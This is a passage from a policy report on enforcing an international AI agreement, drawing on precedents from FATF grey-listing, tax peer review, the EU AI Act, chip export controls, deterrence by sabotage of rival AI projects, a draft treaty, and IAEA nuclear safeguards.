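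The threat of grey-listing can work even if people exaggerate the harm, because a finance minister who believes it will cost billions has a reason to pass the required law. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study, describes how business and civil society groups used the prospect of economic harm to press governments to comply. Enforcement that relies on this belief is less reliable, though, since it could fade if enough listed countries found that little had happened to them.

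The FATF's own review in 2022 found that countries had done much better at adopting the required laws against money laundering than at using them effectively. Similarly, every member of an AI agreement could set up an incident-reporting office, but few of the offices might receive reports.

The system is also hardest on countries that depend on foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging economies and in economies more open to trade. Indonesia, Argentina, Turkey and South Africa, all G20 members, have been on the grey list. The United States has not been listed. FATF evaluators gave it a failing grade in 2016 for letting people own companies anonymously, but it had too few failing grades overall to qualify. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's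 repeated requests.

### Tax avoidance

The G20 used peer review again when it took on tax avoidance by multinational companies. In 2013 it backed an OECD project on "base erosion and profit shifting", which means booking profits in countries where a company has few staff and pays little tax. The project produced fifteen sets of measures in 2015. Four are minimum standards that members agree to let others review, covering harmful tax breaks, abuse of tax treaties, dispute settlement and reporting. Under the reporting standard, a multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million must give its home tax authority its revenue, profit, tax and staff numbers for each country, and the authority shares the figures with other tax authorities.

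More than 140 countries and territories have since joined. Reviewers have examined over 300 preferential tax regimes, and governments have changed or abolished nearly all of those found harmful. The EU reinforces the peer review by taking the minimum standards into account when it compiles its own blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. A small tax haven that ignores its reviewers can therefore have trouble doing business in Europe.

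The later part of the project shows what happens when a large country objects. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of big multinationals. To enforce it, other countries could collect the difference if a company's home country taxed it below the minimum. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. That June the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the scheme, and the wider membership accepted an exemption in January 2026. The rule survives for most other countries, but their ability to collect the tax did not protect the agreement from the United States, which could do them more harm than they could do in return.

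### How often members keep G20 promises

These examples are successes, but most G20 promises have no technical body behind them. The broadest evidence on the rest comes from the G20 Research Group's yearly grades. For each commitment in its sample, the group searches public records for evidence that members acted. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite, then converts the average to a percentage. A member whose work on every commitment was still in progress would therefore score 50%.

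The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) contains the latest full set of compliance scores. It covers 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made at the summit in November 2024. Members averaged 70%, the lowest since the Toronto summit of 2010.

| Member | Riyadh 2020 | Rome 2021 | Bali 2022 | New Delhi 2023 | Rio 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | 81% | 80% | 94% | 27% |
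| China | 85% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 77% |
| India | 68% | 67% | 87% | 72% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 98% | 95% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| European Union | 98% | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Average of all members | 86% | 73% | 79% | 85% | 70% |

The American score collapsed because Joe Biden made the promises in Rio, but Donald Trump was president for most of the period in which the researchers checked them. The United States got full marks on only two of the thirteen commitments, supply chains for the energy transition (which include critical minerals) and fertiliser shortages, and the new administration had its own reasons to act on both. A G20 text agreed in Manchester would be just as exposed to elections. Leaving out the United States would raise the Rio average only to about 72%, so it does not account for the whole decline. According to the G20 Research Group, South Africa's G20 presidency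 reviewed the years from 2008 to 2024 and also noted that summit performance had recently declined.

Even the high scores are weak evidence that the G20 changed anything, because a government that promises what it already planned to do can comply perfectly. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection to treaty compliance figures in 1996, arguing that states keep most of their promises partly because they make easy ones. Many G20 commitments are also easy to keep. The G20 Research Group judged most of the 195 commitments from Johannesburg in 2025 to be weak, and found that they largely promised to carry on with existing work. To measure the G20's influence, researchers would need to know what each government would have done without the summit, and public records do not contain that.

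The choice of commitments also matters. The researchers prefer promises that they can measure and that a member can at least partly carry out within a year, which excludes some of the vaguest and most ambitious ones. The commitment closest to AI in the Rio sample was on digital platforms. In it, members "emphasize the need" for platforms to be transparent and promise to "work with" them. Members averaged 79%, with 13 of the 21 getting full marks and only Mexico scoring −1. Members could keep such a loosely worded promise by doing little, so the high average is weak evidence that the summit changed anyone's policy.

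### National law as the enforcer

National law is the step from finance that carries over most easily to AI. A court can enforce a law against a frontier developer, which has offices, bank accounts and customers, but it cannot enforce a G20 declaration. The most developed example is the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

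The Act sorts models largely by training compute. The European Commission enforces this part of the law and, as a rule of thumb, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The developer of such a model must document how it works and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model dangerous enough, and a developer can argue that its model should not be classified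 that way.

The Commission has powers that the Basel Committee and the FATF lack. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. California's law on frontier models caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

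The Act has only a short record. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only in August 2026. Models already on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 to show how they would meet the rules, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach shows that the reporting duty can get companies to report incidents. It is too early to know whether the Commission would use its heavier powers against an American company that refused to cooperate, particularly after the American response to the minimum tax.

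The Act also has a gap much like the research exemption in the Council of Europe convention. Most of its duties apply only when a company places a model on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps in-house and uses only to develop the next one.

A G20 agreement could still make laws like this one more useful. Under the Act, a developer that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the matching legal duty. If Britain persuaded G20 members to endorse AISI's technical standards, and European standards bodies adopted them, the non-binding G20 text could gain some legal force in the 27 EU countries. Shared definitions would also let a developer write one incident report for several governments.

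Britain is in an awkward position to ask other G20 members to pass national AI laws. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting has some logic, because a law passed first might clash with whatever the G20 agreed. But in the financial precedents, national law turned standards into obligations, and other members may ask why they should legislate before the host does. The United States had no dedicated federal AI law in autumn 2026 either. China does require providers of public AI services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, although its rules focus heavily on the content the systems produce.

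### Who would do the work of the banks?

The EU can penalise companies because they want to sell there. A group of G20 members could use the same leverage by agreeing that only developers that admit independent auditors may sell to their governments, banks or hospitals. This would not need a new international court or the United States' signature. States can also apply harsher pressure through sanctions and chip export controls, which do not require a G20 agreement.

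The FATF's experience suggests that a list of non-compliant developers would not be enough on its own. Banks read the FATF's list because their regulators may punish them for dealing with the wrong customer. A hospital that buys an AI service faces no similar risk today. If national law made the hospital responsible for using a model that no independent auditor had examined, it would ask for an audit, and the developer would have a commercial reason to allow one.

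Market pressure also requires an international body that is a credible judge of state policy, and monitored countries that compete for money from the market. These are roughly the conditions in Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). AI only partly meets the first condition. AISI has expertise, but it belongs to one government. The network of national AI institutes founded in 2024 could grow into something like the Basel Committee, but China did not join it at the start. The Basel Committee also had more than thirty years of practice before the G20 called on it.

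The second test is even harder to meet. Dozens of countries need foreign banks, and a few financial centres control access to them, so the FATF's pressure comes from those centres and falls on other countries. In frontier AI, most of the companies that need regulating are in the United States and China, and most other countries are their customers. Britain, India or Brazil could refuse to buy, but they would then have to accept second-best models. A developer could also stay out of a demanding market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU. And refusing to buy does little to a company that lets anyone download its model for free, as several Chinese developers do.

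The financial crisis also helped the G20 because, by November 2008, losses had already spread from American mortgages to European banks and Asian exporters. Governments could see that another country's lax regulation had cost them money. The AI incidents of 2026 have been alarming, but no finance ministry has yet had to rescue an economy because of one. The United States and China also each see a possible gain in getting ahead of the other in AI, whereas neither stood to gain much from having banks with less capital than the other's.

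One advantage of concentration is that two governments could cover most of the problem by each passing and enforcing a law, because frontier models come from perhaps a dozen companies. By comparison, the FATF has to deal with some 200 jurisdictions, and the tax project with over 140. If either government refuses, the other members can set conditions for the models its companies sell to them, but not for the models those companies keep for their own use.

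## Why would a state keep an AI agreement, and what if it broke it?

A government that signs an AI agreement must still decide, year after year, whether keeping it is worth more than breaking it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of that decision. In each, two rival states either hold back, by keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, or race past it. The numbers below are invented and show how much a state values each outcome.

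| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states can work this out, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept an agreement.

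In the assurance game, a state prefers shared restraint to winning the race alone, so it has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts. It would still race if it expected the rival to race, so mistrust can cause an agreement to fail even when both sides want it. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Inspectors have an easier job in the assurance game, where they mainly have to reassure each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to find cheats, and then someone has to penalize cheating enough to deter it.

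### What leaders believe about AI

Which of the two games the United States and China are in depends largely on what their leaders expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every task. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Persuasion* that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build superintelligence, because nobody could control it. Leaders who agreed with him would be in an assurance game. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the opposite expectation, that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Leaders who expect this have a reason to race.

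A government's estimate of the risk of losing control of superintelligence can determine which of the two games it is in. Suppose it values being the only owner of superintelligence at 100 points more than shared restraint, and losing control of it at 900 points less. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or 50 points more than shared restraint, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, the same sum comes to −100, so it would rather hold back as long as its rival does, with the switch between the two at 10%.

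Expert opinion falls on both sides of that figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, and the rest put the chance lower. Even a government that feared AI might race if it feared its rival more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

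Winning the AGI race may also bring a smaller advantage than the competing states assume. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender used decoys and moved its launchers. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that what leaders believe may matter more than whether Fearon is right. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon could still attack to prevent it.

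Public statements are poor evidence of those beliefs, because they commit a leader to little. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but a leader who wanted only to slow the Americans down would say the same.

States would be less tempted to break much of what Burnham proposes than to break a limit on AI development. Hiding an incident may spare a developer and its government some embarrassment, but it doesn't put them ahead in AI. The calculations that follow matter most for promises to stop or slow something a state badly wants.

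### How likely does detection have to be?

A state that would gain by cheating may still comply if it expects others to catch it. Let B be what it gains if it escapes detection until the gain is secure, L what it loses if others catch it in time, and p the chance that they do. Compliance counts as zero. Cheating is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, and the state complies when that is negative, which means when

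p > B / (B + L).

If B is 100 and L is 50, p must exceed 100/150, or two thirds. Inspectors who caught half of all cheats would not deter this state, because it would still gain 25 points on average by cheating. The table keeps L at 50 and varies B.

| Gain from undetected cheating (B) | Chance of detection needed, if L = 50 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 33% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% |

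As the prize approaches a decisive advantage, a lead rivals could never recover from, detection has to be almost certain unless the loss rises in step with the prize. To keep the required chance of detection at two thirds, the loss would have to be 500 when the prize, B, is 1,000, and 5,000 when it is 10,000. Other governments have few penalties that can grow that much.

The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating in time loses the prize. If it keeps the prize and only suffers the penalty, it is still 50 points ahead in the example with B at 100, and it would cheat even if it knew that others would catch it. Similarly, fining a company for a forbidden training run achieves little if the company keeps the model. A response that stops the project is therefore far more effective than one that only adds a penalty.

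Nobody can put real numbers on B or L for superintelligence, but the formula suggests that states can deter cheating by reducing the gain from it, as well as by inspection and punishment. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, borrowing from measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If a country could withstand a rival's head start, the rival would gain less by cheating, and even imperfect inspections could deter it.

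### Late alarms and false alarms

Detection helps only if it comes before the violator has secured its advantage. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a forbidden training run. If the advantage takes six months to secure, they have a 74% chance of noticing the run in time, which is enough to deter the state whose B is 100 and L is 50. The chance falls to 49% if it takes three months, which is too low to deter that state.

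A developer that used three times as many chips could finish a three-month training run in about one month. The inspectors' chance of detecting it before it ended would then fall to about 20%, unless the bigger site were easier to notice. Other governments also need time to agree on what the inspectors have found and to act on it. Once the run is over, the model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide, so a correct accusation may come too late to undo the gain.

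An alarm is weak evidence when few states cheat, although acting on the first one would save time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states, or 5%, are cheating. If an alarm goes off for 90% of the cheats and 10% of the 950 honest states, it flags 45 cheats and 95 honest states. Only 45 of those 140 states, or about 32%, are cheating, so about two in three accusations based on an alarm alone would be wrong.

A second check helps a lot if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. If an inspection as accurate as the alarm also found a problem, the chance that the state was cheating would rise to 81%. If governments acted on the alarm alone, most of the states they punished would be innocent. That would also weaken deterrence, because states would have less to gain from complying.

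The result depends heavily on the starting assumption that 5% of states cheat. A government that thinks half of all states cheat should conclude from the same alarm that there is a 90% chance of cheating. Washington and Beijing could therefore reason correctly from the same evidence about a Chinese data centre and still disagree about whether China had probably broken the agreement.

### Do states mostly cheat on purpose?

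Under the deterrence formula, a government breaks an agreement when it expects to gain by doing so. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American experts on arms control and international law, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that this is usually wrong, because states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. They thought most breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous or because a government lacks the money, skill or control over its own companies to do what it promised, while some governments just need more time. They therefore recommended clearer rules, technical help and a duty to explain lapses, and thought sanctions were usually too burdensome to be much use.

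Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states keep promises partly because they make easy ones. They concluded that the further a treaty moves states from what they would have done anyway, the more they can gain by cheating and the more enforcement it needs. A good record of compliance with undemanding treaties is therefore little evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

The economist Scott Barrett argued that, without a world government, a treaty must enforce itself. Each party must gain more from staying in than from leaving, and the others must be better off carrying out their threats to punish a party that leaves than backing down. In his models of environmental treaties, agreements that met these conditions often had few members or changed little. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did much better. It restricted trade in the harmful chemicals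 with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost that trade, and members had an interest in imposing the restrictions.

The record of past treaties cannot easily settle this dispute, because states choose which treaties to join. For AI, each side may be right about different promises. The Hugging Face incident fell below California's reporting threshold, and Google disagreed with its critics about what the Seoul commitments required. Better definitions would help in both cases, and a poorer G20 member might need experts more than threats. But a government could fully understand a cap on training its country's best models, be able to comply, and still see a reason to break it. Vague wording can also be deliberate, since a state that expects to cheat has a good reason to negotiate for it.

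### What could other governments do about a breach?

The easiest response to a violation is to publicize it. Governments, companies and researchers can all make the accusation, though a government may have to reveal how its spies found out. Publicity embarrasses governments that care about their standing and gives parliaments and investors something to act on. The threat is credible because it is so easy to carry out, but a great power can usually withstand the embarrassment. The EU, for example, has for years tolerated a published finding that its bank capital rules fall short.

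A state can also respond to a breach by ending its own compliance. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The threat to do this is believable because carrying it out frees the injured state from a burden. But it works only if the state that cheated values the other's restraint. Britain or Brazil could hardly pressure the United States by threatening to train frontier models of their own, so in practice the threat is useful mainly to the United States and China. In an assurance game, carrying it out also ends the mutual restraint that both states wanted.

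Reciprocity is strongest when states expect to deal with each other for a long time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3) if its rival responds by racing from then on. Cheating leaves it better off only if it expects fewer than one further round. Reciprocity helps sustain trade agreements because states expect no last round. But a state that expects superintelligence to settle the contest for good may think there will be no next round, in which case the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

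Losing market access can hurt companies that want to sell abroad, but customers in the closed market must then accept worse models, and Washington has already threatened retaliation over the minimum tax. Broader sanctions, such as freezing assets or banning trade, hurt both sides more. Only large economies can do much damage with them, and their own firms lose business. Heavy Western sanctions in 2022 did not make Russia call off its invasion of Ukraine. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced wide export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and weeks later Washington suspended a new export restriction of its own as part of a truce. Sanctions would be easier to threaten against a middling power that broke an AI agreement than against the United States or China.

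The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every state, but a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it. Later that year, the General Assembly began holding a debate after each veto, so a permanent member that blocks action against itself still faces publicity. The Council could still be useful against a smaller country that sheltered a forbidden AI project, if all five permanent members wanted the project stopped.

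### Denying chips

Restricting a state's supply of AI chips comes closer to removing what it would gain by breaking the agreement, because it cannot easily train a frontier model without enough of them. Few governments can impose such a restriction. Miotti points out that one manufacturer in Taiwan makes almost all of the best chips, using machines from one Dutch company and mostly following designs by the American firm Nvidia.

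The United States showed how far its power extends on 16 November 2026, when it restricted remote access to computing power in data centres abroad. Its earlier controls covered chip shipments, and Chinese companies had got round them by renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in another country on the American list, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such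 customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Suppliers must also obtain licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Indonesia and Brazil are G20 members, but the United States did not need other countries' agreement to set these rules or the penalties for evading them. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on governments that tolerate evasion, or put companies on its trade blacklist.

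Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not say who its customers are, American officials presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so the supplier cannot benefit from not knowing. An AI agreement could treat a refusal to admit inspectors in a similar way, which would ease the problem that a missing report proves nothing.

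The rule doesn't enforce any safety promise, however. It is meant to protect an American advantage, and Katten stresses that it requires licences and does not ban sales outright. As a model for enforcement it has several weaknesses:

- It came late. Access from abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, passes on.
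- It is expensive for the side imposing it. Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.
- Politics can soften it. Trump had put off tougher limits before his visit to China, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration he said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.
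- It invites retaliation. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

A more basic difficulty with using chip controls to enforce an agreement is that China already faces them, whether or not it keeps any promise about AI safety. A penalty deters only if the state can avoid it by complying, so Washington would first have to offer China more chips in return for compliance and then threaten to take them away. Trump has suggested that sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips might be possible in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. That might serve as an opening offer, though he didn't connect it to safety. No foreign government could use chips this way against the United States without help from Taiwan or the Netherlands, which both depend on American protection.

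### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, think that great powers will restrain each other by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without expecting to be destroyed itself. They argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that states would break even a verified one without a threat of force behind it.

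The escalation described in the paper begins with spying on a rival's laboratory. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that months of work produce disappointing results. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable the data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and the last is threatening targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that this standoff already exists and that states only have to recognise it. A state could also use the threat of attack to demand inspections, since a rival that wants to protect its ordinary AI services has reason to show that they are harmless.

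Sabotage is an attractive deterrent because a state that cheats would gain nothing from a damaged training run. Critics doubt that leaders would believe a threat of sabotage, or know when to carry one out.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a state can keep advancing without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a clear line, and that the process would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. That is a better line than "superintelligence", but it is still blurry if companies hand over their research to AI gradually, as AISI's letter suggests they are beginning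 to do.

Wildeford and Delaney also question whether the effects of sabotage would last, because a country can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Their strongest argument is about escalation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who believed this might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American officials expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

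AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real advance or attack a harmless project because it misread the signs. With the error rates used earlier, a government that always attacked at the first alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories must also be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for foreign spies to watch and sabotage them. If laboratories became very good at keeping out hackers, foreign states could stop them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

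Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, and called such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They probably do, but being able to attack doesn't show that a president would risk a war by doing so. The threat is also useless against small breaches. The Manchester Compact is most likely to contain promises such as reporting incidents on time, and no government would bomb a data centre over a late report.

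### A draft treaty with force behind it

The fullest attempt to write enforcement into an AI agreement comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Many existing models were trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. A company renting just under the computing power that triggers the new American licence rule could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks.

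The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would work under it. When one party suspects another, events would follow a timetable:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a particular suspected site. The Council must approve it by consensus.
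3. The accused state lets inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Both it and the accuser must have approved the members of the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats them as a last resort, to be used only after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short. A state that takes such action must publicly explain its purpose and what would end it. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is necessary and proportionate. The draft presents these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but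 Article 51 covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

The timetable is quick enough to meet some of the concern about late detection, and the inspection stage gives an accused state a chance to clear itself after a false alarm. But because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres, much as it could veto a Security Council resolution. Any party with "credible evidence" may take Protective Actions, including an attack, without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. In a dispute between the two main powers, the accused could therefore use the Council to block an inspection but not an attack. The draft reduces this problem a little by letting each country run its own verification effort with full access to the technical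 body's data. An agreement between two nuclear powers would be safer if the accused could not block inspections.

A state that wants to leave the treaty must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it later pursued superintelligence, the other states could still attack its facilities. The draft concedes that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and mentions that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. It also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the will to sign anything like it, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building, which is closer to what a G20 declaration could contain.

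Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards against sudden withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install a switch in the other's data centres that could permanently shut them down. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so they would soon stop working in a state that quit the agreement. If the devices could be made secure, either approach would remove much of the gain from an open breach without requiring a vote or a missile strike. Each government would also have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

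## How well have weapons inspections worked?

Rival governments have argued since the early Cold War over how much access to give each other's inspectors. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, the difficulty was verifying a ban on underground explosions. Instruments abroad could pick up the tremor, but seismologists could not always tell a small test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and Moscow countered with three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow said it might accept two or three.

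Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. Khrushchev thought more than three would amount to spying. American officials replied that the Soviets could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

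No technical expert had worked out either number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls each a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The difference might have mattered little. If, hypothetically, 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither number of inspections came close to guaranteeing detection.

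In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections a year. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. On 5 August they signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. American officials began preparing larger underground tests that month, and most nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty.

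### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the longest experience of inspecting a dangerous technology that also has peaceful uses. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The routine, which NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes in more detail, has five main steps:

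1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility that holds it.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of what it holds, receives and ships.
3. The IAEA puts seals on containers and equipment and installs cameras. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows that someone has.
4. Inspectors visit to count items, take samples, check the seals and compare what they find with the accounts.
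5. If the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors compare the amount of plutonium a plant should have with the amount they measure. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, the missing kilogram may only be a measurement error, and the IAEA assumes that a bomb needs about 8 kg. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The accounts alone can't show that no plutonium was diverted from a plant of that size, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

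The IAEA does this work with a fairly small staff. It reports that in 2021 it regularly sent about 275 inspectors into the field to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations and to verify some 27,900 seals.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Safeguards were designed to catch a state that took material from a declared plant, but Iraq, an NPT member, built undeclared plants instead. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre in the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which makes it usable in reactor fuel or, if taken further, in bombs. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been shown. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors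 tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

Iraq's declaration was correct as far as it went, but incomplete. The IAEA distinguishes between correctness and completeness, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same distinction. Inspectors can check correctness by examining what a state has shown them, but to check completeness they have to search for what it hasn't. According to OTA, the former research office of the US Congress, the IAEA had neither the political backing nor the resources for such searches before 1991. Even after the Gulf War, inspectors relied partly on intelligence agencies and informants, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out.

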